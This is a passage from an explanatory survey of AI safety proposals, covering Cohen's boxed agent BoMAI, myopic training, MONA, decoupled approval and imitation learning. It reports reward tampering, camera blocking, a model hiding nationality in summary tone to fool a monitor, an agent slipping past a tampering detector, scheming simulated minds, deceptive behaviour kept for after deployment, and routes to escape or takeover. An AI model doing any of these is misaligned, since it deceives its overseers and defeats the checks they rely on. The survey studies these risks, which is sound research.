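The theorem doesn't establish how small β has to be. If a dangerous model needs only one extra cell, a β of 0.5 only halves its weight, and dividing it by 1,000 would take a β of 0.001. But the same penalty applies to useful memory. With β at 0.001, a model that needs ten more cells to represent the operator properly has to fit the past data 10³⁰ times better than a cruder model before BoMAI will adopt it. A severe penalty may therefore keep BoMAI from learning an accurate model for a very long time.

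### Evidence for the memory assumption

Cohen and colleagues used OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks for reinforcement learners, to see whether larger environments require more memory. For each of ten tasks, they chose the agent with the smallest network among those that used neural networks and scored above the median. They measured a network's size by the width of its widest hidden layer, and a task's size by how many numbers describe its state.

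| Numbers describing the state | Width of the widest layer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 (two tasks) |
| 11 | 64 and 110 (two tasks) |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 (two tasks) |

The widths do tend to rise, but this is weak evidence for the assumption. Programmers chose the widths and may have made some networks larger than necessary. The widths for two tasks of the same size also differ by a factor of four. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison only to show that the assumption can be tested. A better test would compare an environment with the same environment plus something extra, but they had found no such data.

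David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, raised an objection in the forum thread that could undermine the assumption. The operator thinks about what will happen after leaving the room, so a model may have to simulate those events to predict what the operator will type. A dangerous model could reuse this simulation and need little or no extra memory. Krueger was responding to an earlier version of BoMAI, whose prior penalized computing time instead of memory, but the point applies to both. Cohen replied that the operator's expectations would not cover everything in the outside world that matters, so the dangerous model would still have more to simulate. He may be right, but if the difference in memory is small, β would have to be very small.

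### Before the guarantee takes effect

As "asymptotically" in the paper's title indicates, the guarantee applies only after some unknown number of episodes. The theorem does not rule out BoMAI using a dangerous model before then. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, so one successful act of tampering in an early episode could make the theorem irrelevant.

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period should be safe too. BoMAI would soon learn that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, and the mentor could teach it this deliberately. It never observes the outside world directly, so it would need much longer to learn enough to form an elaborate plan there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but an agent that had already read a large part of the internet would know a great deal about the outside world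 before its first episode.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested in the thread that the most successful world-model might contain a mind. BoMAI's models include every computer program, and some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent life could evolve. The inhabitants might realize that someone was using their universe to make predictions. They could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on the model, and then make a false prediction that led BoMAI to manipulate the operator.

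Another participant pointed out that such a model would lose weight each time it made a false prediction, so it could cause trouble only a finite number of times. The asymptotic result would still hold, as long as nothing disastrous happened in the meantime. When Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned how the original prior would behave before the limit, Cohen estimated that there was perhaps a one in five chance that scheming models of this kind would dominate. He called this very high and later replaced the prior.

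Cohen's main reply to Dai was that simulating a scheming mind takes longer than just making the predictions, so a penalty on computing time would favor the honest program. This reply doesn't directly apply to the published version, which penalizes memory use during episodes but does not penalize computation between episodes, when the simulated minds could do much of their planning.

### Keeping the room sealed

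If information could leave the room during an episode, events outside might affect the rewards before they were fixed. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a box that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits inside a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box, with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass.

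If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. The hardest leak to stop is sound traveling through the solid support that holds up the glass box. They would dampen this sound and then mask it with random noise. They also consider neutrinos, tiny particles that pass through almost everything. An outside detector might in theory be used to locate the operator from the neutrinos their body blocked, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

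One participant in the forum thread would not trust such a box to hold a superintelligent agent, which might understand physics better than its designers. The same person argued that the box would not have to be secure if BoMAI didn't want to get out, and that BoMAI would not have to be safe if it couldn't get out.

Cohen disagreed, seeing the box as a way to remove what the agent could gain by escaping, rather than to hold back an agent that wants to escape. In his view, BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure". This answers the dilemma but not the worry about unknown physics, because BoMAI would still use a leak if that raised the current episode's reward, even though it wouldn't search for one in order to be free.

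### Persuading the operator

Inside the room, BoMAI can raise its reward by influencing the operator, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI will answer no, because the episode ends if the operator leaves for the hospital. Cohen conceded that BoMAI can only do tasks for which the operator can assign a reward without leaving.

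Cohen and colleagues think people can solve deception by trial and error because it isn't catastrophic. If an answer turns out to be wrong, the operators learn from it. Before they act on the next proposal, they can use an episode to ask for the best argument that it will fail. Dai objected that every such argument may have a misleading counterargument, so the operators could face an exponentially growing tree of claims.

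The 2021 version suggests putting two agents in the room to debate a yes-or-no question. One is rewarded if the operator decides yes, the other if the operator decides no, and both lose if the door opens early. Outside a box, either debater would have an incentive to gain power and settle the debate by force. Dai still saw a problem, because a losing debater could warn that its opponent was manipulating the operator, who could not check this without reading more of the opponent's writing.

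BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it received a high reward. Cohen and colleagues don't think this threat would be credible, because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

The more serious danger may be one that BoMAI doesn't aim for. Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, given long enough episodes and answers, the best way to earn reward would be hypnosis or something like it. For example, BoMAI might give the operator a worldview in which BoMAI deserved the maximum reward. The operator might then leave the room and spread that worldview, even though BoMAI had no incentive to make that happen. In the worst case, the worldview could permanently limit what humanity achieves. Dai also objected that "benign" promised too much, and Cohen replaced it with "unambitious" in the paper's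 title.

Cohen replied that side effects this extreme would be surprising, and that surprising outcomes are unlikely when nothing is optimizing for them. He thought people could watch for manipulation and adjust the setup, for example by adding a second person who observes the operator and can end the episode. Dai answered that each adjustment would be another chance to run into a catastrophic form of persuasion.

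The operator's beliefs are no more stable, in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, than the tastes of the users in their recommendation service, because BoMAI earns its reward by changing those beliefs. A more capable agent would probably be more persuasive, which would increase the danger.

A related objection was that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be hard compared with other tasks, and thought people could make it harder still. The objector saw a trade-off, because a BoMAI that could not manipulate the operator would have more reason to look for a flaw in the box. Cohen agreed that the design would be unsafe if the box had such a flaw.

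### BoMAI and oracles

BoMAI resembles an oracle, a proposed type of AI that only answers questions. An oracle's answers usually go straight to the outside world, so an oracle that maximized long-term reward could choose its answers for their effects there. Restricting it to text would not remove that motive. BoMAI's output also eventually reaches the outside world through the operator's memory, but only after its rewards for the episode are fixed.

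Cohen and colleagues also describe a variant that is closer to an oracle and has an incentive to tell the truth. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states how likely it is. The variant tries to maximize the expected logarithm of the probability that the operator gave to what happens, so it gains nothing by making the operator too confident. If it considers an event 80% likely, its expected score is about −0.50 when the operator says 80%, but −0.93 when the operator says 99%.

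The variant learns from a record of which earlier events happened, and it predicts this record as if its actions could not affect it, so it has no incentive to make its predictions come true. It still needs the box because, without one, it would have an incentive to replace the operator with a better predictor.

Cohen noted in the forum thread that this variant might not answer the question. Asked how to cure cancer, it might reply that the operator had bigger gaps in their knowledge of economics and explain a few economic principles instead. Choosing events related to the question would make a useful answer more likely.

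In either form, BoMAI can't run a laboratory, manage a company or respond to events as they unfold. It can help people only through what it tells the operator, who must understand it, remember it and act on it after leaving the box. Cohen suggested sending in a leading cancer researcher, who would test BoMAI's proposals outside and come back better able to judge the next one. A machine could also do the scoring, for example by making a protein that BoMAI had designed and measuring how it behaved, but the machine would have to be inside the box, and people would still have to decide what to do with the protein. Christiano warned that anyone who relied on answers that merely looked good would soon fall behind competitors whose AI advisors had fewer restrictions.

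## Short planning horizons without a sealed room

BoMAI has both a short horizon and a sealed room, and few useful jobs could be done inside the room. A short horizon alone would be much easier to use, but researchers mean at least three different things by "myopic".

A myopic agent may discount future reward steeply. With the discount factor γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, and with γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. An episodic agent such as BoMAI instead counts every reward until the episode ends and nothing afterward. "Myopic" can also describe training in which each action is reinforced only by feedback on that action, not by later rewards. That feedback may be a judgment about the distant future, so an agent trained this way can still learn to carry out long plans.

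### What fits inside the horizon

A short horizon removes the incentive to experiment, as in the example with the sheet of paper, and the incentive to attempt a takeover that takes time. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its job. To seize control of its reward, it would have to go 50 steps without any, and would then receive 1 per step. Over H steps, the takeover yields H − 50 and the job yields 0.6 × H, so the takeover yields more only if H is greater than 125. An agent that counts reward over only the next 100 steps would keep doing its job.

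This protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable. If the agent could take control in 5 steps, doing so would be worthwhile over any horizon longer than 12.5 steps. To choose a safe horizon, designers would have to know how quickly the agent could take control.

An agent may gain from a takeover even if it takes longer than the horizon. Cohen's counterexample is an agent that is rewarded for one hour but can break the clock within ninety minutes. If the program uses the clock to decide which rewards count, an agent that set the clock back could keep collecting reward that counted toward the hour. It would then have a reason to work toward this from the start, even through half an hour without reward. "One hour" and "until the clock shows one hour" fit all past data equally well, like the distal and proximal models of the magic box.

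### Training that favors later episodes

Training can also produce an agent that sacrifices reward now for reward later, even if its designers set γ to 0. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs that change the data they will encounter later, such as a news recommender that changes its readers' tastes. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

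| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by a full point. A myopic agent should therefore always defect, even though constant cooperation would earn more over time.

A standard learning algorithm with γ at 0 did learn to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but the populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate were getting higher rewards by the time the program compared them, so it copied them. Cooperation emerged more often with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

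Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with the higher rewards from the previous move. The algorithm treated this correlation as a benefit of cooperating.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This mostly worked in the prisoner's dilemma, though learners in one setting still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had changed readers' interests faster and further than ordinary training. Developers who train several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best results over a month may unintentionally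 create the same pressure.

### Agents that reason past the horizon

The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent's own reasoning gives no weight to later payoffs. It acknowledges that nobody has defined myopic cognition precisely and describes several ways an agent that cares only about the present might still act for the future.

In its main example, pressing a button gives an agent 1 point in this episode but takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. A myopic agent should press, but it may refrain if it believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. It should then expect −9 points if it presses, because its predecessor probably pressed too, and 0 if it refrains, although its choice can't affect what its predecessor did.

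An agent that is unsure what time it is may also refrain from pressing the button. If pressing earns 1 point but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of them expects to lose by pressing. In another case, an agent can give up 1 point to give its predecessor 10. It may do so if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should ever exist. An agent may also myopically pursue a different goal, such as never pressing the button.

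The essay warns that such an agent might behave well in training so that it, or a later version of it, could do something else after deployment. The essay proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory" that ignores these considerations. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, comes close, but an agent using it might rewrite itself to use a different one. A commenter expected ordinary training to teach reward-seeking agents to press the button, but thought that selection among whole policies, as in population-based training, could teach them to cooperate.

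### Approval in place of later reward

The name of MONA, the training method from the section on causal diagrams, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In a state s, it favors the action a with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, which the overseer gives without seeing what the action leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the agent's later rewards instead of r_A.

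Suppose the agent takes the first step of a plan to tamper with its reward. Under ordinary training, the high reward at the end reinforces that step. Under MONA, only the overseer's opinion of the step at the time can reinforce it. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), one of the method's designers argues that the overseer doesn't have to recognize the plan. Preparations for tampering usually look odd, and the overseer only has to rate them slightly below ordinary work.

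Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a sensor that the agent can block. In a four-by-four grid, an agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each step that doesn't put a box in. It can push one box in front of the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution took 6 steps, it would earn 0.95 points, while a 16-step solution that blocked the camera would earn 1.86.

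To calculate approval, the researchers trained an expert policy that pushes in only one box, then worked out how much reward it would collect from each position. This expert stops after one box even if the camera is blocked, so the approval doesn't favor blocking. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from 1 (MONA) to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few steps and eventually from all of them.

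When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. But it still solved the task without tampering at horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps, by Lindner's estimate. The safe range extended further if blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, nobody would know in advance how many steps the shortest way to tamper takes.

When the researchers repeated the test with neural networks, ordinary training led to tampering in two of three runs, while MONA led to none. MONA also stopped the tampering in a network that started out blocking the camera every time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the original team's published data. Tampering was 91.5% under ordinary training and 0% under MONA, which solved the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

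The other two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In one, the model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The correct answers in the data always matched nationality, but they matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

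The model given ordinary training exceeded that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having very low debt for her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little money left over. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

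The third setting was the programming task in which ordinary training produced trivially easy tests. A second language model graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. Filan asked why MONA didn't also lead to easy tests, since easy tests were correct and should have received full marks. Lindner replied that nothing in the training pushed the model toward them, and that the grader probably had a slight preference for thorough tests. The team did not try a grader that scored only correctness, so this preference may explain part of the result.

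MONA did not stop the model from cheating within a single step. The model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. They argue that people can detect and fix such tricks more easily than multi-step plans.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on approval that is not "reverse-engineered from outcomes", as Farquhar and colleagues put it. In a variant of the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used its score as the approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned to cheat again, by writing summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality.

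The MONA paper lists other sources of approval, from safest to least safe. An overseer could approve only steps that would help the overseer finish the task alone. A less restrictive overseer could judge how useful a step would be to the agent. Traders in a prediction market might know more than the overseer, but they could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that it came from cheating. If the overseer waits for the final reward and works backward from it to judge each step, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

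Heath ran an early test of approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it belonged to tampering, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never tampered, but it solved the camera task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has hardly learned to push boxes is unlikely to tamper, so this result is only weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The test also did not extend MONA to new language-model tasks.

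Lindner points out that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, because it optimizes one response at a time. Developers might let a research agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. He suggests using the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic harm. Like the horizon, the step would shrink as the agent became more capable.

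### Rating one action and taking another

Under MONA, the agent can still gain by tampering with the approval for its current step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a design meant to remove this incentive too. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and the rating affects only the rated action.

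For example, suppose the overseer rates honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the agent asks about the actions it takes, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1. If it chooses which action to ask about independently of which action it takes, tampering adds the 10 points to the rating of whichever action it asked about. An agent that tampers a fifth of the time will then see an average rating of 3 for work and 2 for tampering, and this one-point gap stays the same however often it tampers.

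Uesato and colleagues proved that tampering then doesn't change the expected training update. The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. An agent that persuaded its overseer to like tampering would raise one rating and not the other, so the proof wouldn't cover that case. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that the overseer has to learn something about an action to rate it, and that anything they learn may also influence them. Telling the overseer less reduces this influence but makes the ratings less accurate.

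The team tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the rating, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. It had to gather small apples worth 1 point each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so the overseer had unusually good foresight. The table gives results for agents trained with policy gradients or Q-learning, along with three comparisons.

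| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
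| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval. Agents that received approval for their own actions did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients it brought tampering down to the level of an agent that gained nothing by it. The agent with the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

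### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo, who also worked on decoupled approval, argued in 2020 that myopic training has high costs and no clear safety benefit. One of his arguments is that approval can always be converted into reward. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, define the reward as

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. If an action has an approval of 8, the best next action has an approval of 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward is −1. An agent that maximizes the long-term sum of these rewards ranks its actions exactly as the approval does. Ngo concluded that the two kinds of training favor the same behavior, and that both may produce an agent that plans far ahead.

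Ngo recognized that this equivalence fails if the agent can influence its training, which is the case that matters for reward intervention. If an agent can raise its feedback at certain moments, a far-sighted learner will seek out those moments, while a myopic learner will only take advantage of them when they occur, as the approval agents in REALab did. But Ngo doubted that an agent would discover by accident how to tamper with reasonably well-protected training code. An agent that found a way would probably already want to tamper, and he thought researchers should concentrate on preventing that intention from forming. Cohen's agent tampers deliberately, to test a hypothesis about its reward.

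Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, agreed that myopic training doesn't make an agent think myopically. He defended it by arguing that a small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophe worthwhile for the agent, while a small mistake in approval probably won't. An agent rewarded for each berry it collects has a reason to take over the world to get more berries, but an overseer who saw it trying would disapprove. Ngo replied that an overseer who can notice the attempt could also penalize it through an ordinary reward function, and that an overseer who approves whatever leads to more berries will also approve of gaining power.

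Ngo's other example is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the overseer imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade them, and they will approve the paragraph that leads to it. When Filan put this argument to Lindner, Lindner conceded that the best policy under MONA could behave this way, but he thought training was unlikely to find such a policy because each step toward it would have to earn approval on its own.

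Filan identified the dangerous case as one where the overseer foresees a good result but not how the agent will achieve it. For example, the agent might set up a company, and the overseer can predict its profits but not its methods. An overseer who foresaw neither the profits nor the methods would have no reason to approve, and one who foresaw both would refuse.

### Good steps that the overseer cannot recognize

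An overseer who can't see why a step is good won't reward it, so the agent loses good strategies along with the harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, but it proved to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo this move. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought a top player might have approved it after some study. But people see the point of some new opening moves found by programs only after looking about ten moves ahead.

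The loss also affects routine work. In one of Ngo's examples, an agent sends an email, and nobody can tell whether it was a good one until the reply comes. Ordinary training can credit the email after the reply comes, but a myopic overseer has to judge it at once. If the agent is building a rocket, the overseer has to know months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

The agent can still become better than its overseer, because people can often recognize a good idea that they would not have had. Lindner said this often happens to him with research proposals. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval matches the reward an expert would collect after each action, MONA produces an agent at least as good as that expert. The agent improves on the expert by choosing the best action at each step, but it values each action by what the expert could do afterward, so it gives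 no credit to a step that only a better player could exploit.

Giving the agent a slightly longer horizon doesn't always recover lost performance. Suppose one path brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first path, for a total of 91. One that looks two steps ahead chooses the second, for a total of −91. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most of their reward hacking. They intended it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate. Those agents are also the most likely to have good ideas that an overseer would reject.

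## Agents that imitate people

An imitator is a program fitted to predict what a particular person or policy, the demonstrator, would do in each situation. It acts by sampling from its prediction, so if it predicts that the demonstrator would turn left 90% of the time, it turns left 90% of the time. An agent trained with MONA can still gain something by influencing the overseer who rates its current step, but an imitator has nothing comparable to gain.

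In the magic-box example, an imitator would hold the sheet of paper in front of the camera only if it predicted that the demonstrator would. It may be able to work out how the paper would affect the camera, but it doesn't choose actions for their effects. Cohen says in the Hear This Idea interview that this kind of training could be called a very myopic form of reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct prediction. But the training program compares each prediction with something the demonstrator has already done, so the imitator has no future reward to protect.

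### Imitation without a second chance

An imitator is only as safe as its predictions are accurate, and small errors can grow. A program that copies a careful driver may drift toward the edge of the road, where the driver never goes. It has no examples of what to do there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that an imitator with an error rate of ε in the demonstrator's usual situations could make up to T²ε errors over T steps. At an error rate of one in 10,000, that allows an average of one error over 100 steps, compared with 0.01 if errors did not compound.

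In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that all earlier theory of imitation learning assumed an environment that restarts. But a sales representative who emails clients can't restart a relationship that has gone wrong. The paper presents an imitator for such cases, which learns while it acts and asks the demonstrator to take over when it is unsure.

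The imitator starts with a set of demonstrator models, which are policies the demonstrator might be following, and gives each a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, but only on actions the demonstrator chose. If it also learned from its own actions, a chance early choice would raise the weight of the models that favored it, and the imitator could develop a habit the demonstrator never had. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) adopts a similar rule for a broader theory, in which agents learn only from how the world responds to their actions.

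At each step, the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the n-th model if

w(πₙ | h) ≥ α × [w(π₁ | h) + … + w(πₙ | h)]

where α is a small number set by the designers. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α at 0.1, the imitator keeps the first two. The third would need a weight of at least 0.098. With α at 0.05, it keeps the third as well.

The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder, θ, as its probability of asking the demonstrator to choose.

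| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If model A is correct, the demonstrator takes action 2 10% of the time when asked, so the total probability of action 2 is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. An imitator that averaged the two models with equal weights would take action 2 with probability 0.25. The difference matters most for actions the demonstrator would never take. If model A gave action 2 a probability of zero, the averaging imitator would still take it 20% of the time, while the cautious imitator would never take it as long as it kept model A.

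Cohen and colleagues tried the method in a small simulation of a travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants a "yes" for each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences 100 times better than their own, so a client who always wants a star quits after one restaurant without one.

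With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs. Each run had 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation. No client quit. After 1,000 steps of one run, the most probable model assigned a probability of 0.22 to a particular recommendation for the second client, but another model the imitator still kept assigned it only 0.11. The imitator therefore made that recommendation on its own with a probability of 0.11.

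### Bounds on questions and rare events

The theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is in the collection of models. The theorems about how events unfold also assume fairness, which means that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A client who replies differently after learning that a program wrote an email would violate this assumption.

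Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator keeps the true policy among its top models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. They also proved that the sum of θ³ over all steps has an expected value of at most

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

As with BoMAI's calls to its mentor, the probability of asking, θ, must fade toward zero but might never reach it. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes over all steps would be only about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

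A smaller α makes the imitator more likely to keep the true policy, but it also increases s. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, the imitator has at least a 99% chance of always keeping the true policy, and with two possible actions, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. Dividing α by ten would raise this minimum to 99.9% but multiply s by a thousand. The bound is also extremely loose. In the travel agency, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight, but the imitator asked only a few hundred times.

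The safety result follows from how the imitator chooses actions. As long as it keeps the true policy, its total probability of taking any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is its probability of asking the demonstrator. If it asks with probability 0.3 at each of ten steps and never asks again, any resulting sequence of events is at most 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

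To turn this into a general guarantee, suppose a bad event would have a probability of p within t steps if the demonstrator chose every action. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the imitator keeps the true policy throughout, is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3) / 3)]³

This bound approaches zero as p does, but very slowly, because an unlikely event might be one in which the imitator goes on asking much longer than usual. With the value of s above and 1,000 steps, p would have to be below about one in 10^7,300,000 for the bound to fall below 1. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible, but it provides almost no assurance about events that are merely very rare. It is much more useful for things the demonstrator would never do, since their probability stays at zero.

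A related theorem shows that the KL divergence between the course of events under the imitator and under the demonstrator grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step shrinks toward zero. The imitator may fail to cause some events that the demonstrator would, but it won't cause events that the demonstrator wouldn't.

Cohen and colleagues consider the main weakness to be the assumption that one of the models is true, since no computer model will match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator would avoid certain bad events if the closest available model rarely caused them, but they did not prove this. Designers also have to set α well below w without knowing w. Letting the demonstrator choose every action at first would usually help, because it would raise the weight of the true policy.

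### The argument that imitators are safe

An agent that imitates a person perfectly is only as safe as that person. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that this level of safety is enough to rule out human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's death if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

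In a forum thread about an earlier draft of the paper (Grilo, 2024), Matthew Barnett objected that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to. He said we have "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly could. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubted that imitation would make them powerful enough to take over.

Grilo replied that people benefit less and less from additional resources. Someone with $10 million would rather invest it safely than gamble on reaching $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share this preference. Grilo added that people tend to gain power gradually, and that many imitators would exist at once and restrain one another. Barnett answered that people gain power gradually because they have no faster way. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people, given the chance, took $10 trillion without broad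 consent.

Barnett's objection weakens the argument's claim about control more than its claim about extinction. People's writing and behavior contain a lot of evidence that they don't want everyone to die, even if nobody has had the power to decide whether everyone does. But a tyrant who keeps humanity alive would still be a disaster, and the simple argument gives little reason to think an imitator wouldn't behave like one.

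Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some people want mass death, including some religious extremists and radical environmentalists, and that an agent imitating them would be dangerous. Grilo expected these groups to lack the money to train the most powerful models. This reply depends on who will control the technology, which could change as the cost of a given level of ability falls.

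### Wrong explanations of human behavior

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments, restated in their own words, that an imitator would or could cause extinction. Three of the arguments are about an imitator that learns the wrong explanation for the behavior it has seen.

David Krueger argues that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often simpler to describe than "achieve X as a person would". In some situations, people may act so competently that the simpler description fits their behavior. An imitator that adopted it would pursue X in the best possible way, which might include taking over the world to ensure X.

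Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator's model has to fit all its data. A model in which people act like perfect optimizers in a few special contexts is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Also, no human behavior looks like perfect optimization in this sense. Someone who agonizes for hours over a paper's wording is very thorough, but is easy to tell apart from someone who seizes the world's resources to get the wording right.

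The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a program, trained to imitate human text, that comes to treat its recent outputs as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It continues the story as it predicts such stories go, and takes over the world. Branwen considers this only plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter see no reason for the program to favor this explanation over the true one, that people wrote the text, unless someone deliberately starts it on such a story. Even then, it would write what a human author would write. An author can describe a character conquering a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one, even in a document connected to the internet.

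This reply also partly answers Barnett, because it relies on the imitator's lack of ability rather than its good intentions. It is weaker if an imitator can combine many authors' knowledge into a plan that none of them could have written.

Paul Christiano's argument resembles Wei Dai's worry about BoMAI, that a successful world-model might contain a scheming mind. In Christiano's version, beings in a simulated universe broadcast observations that happen to match the human data, then insert mistakes that lead people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests. Christiano considers it possible, but not likely, that the argument is correct for the systems people will actually build.

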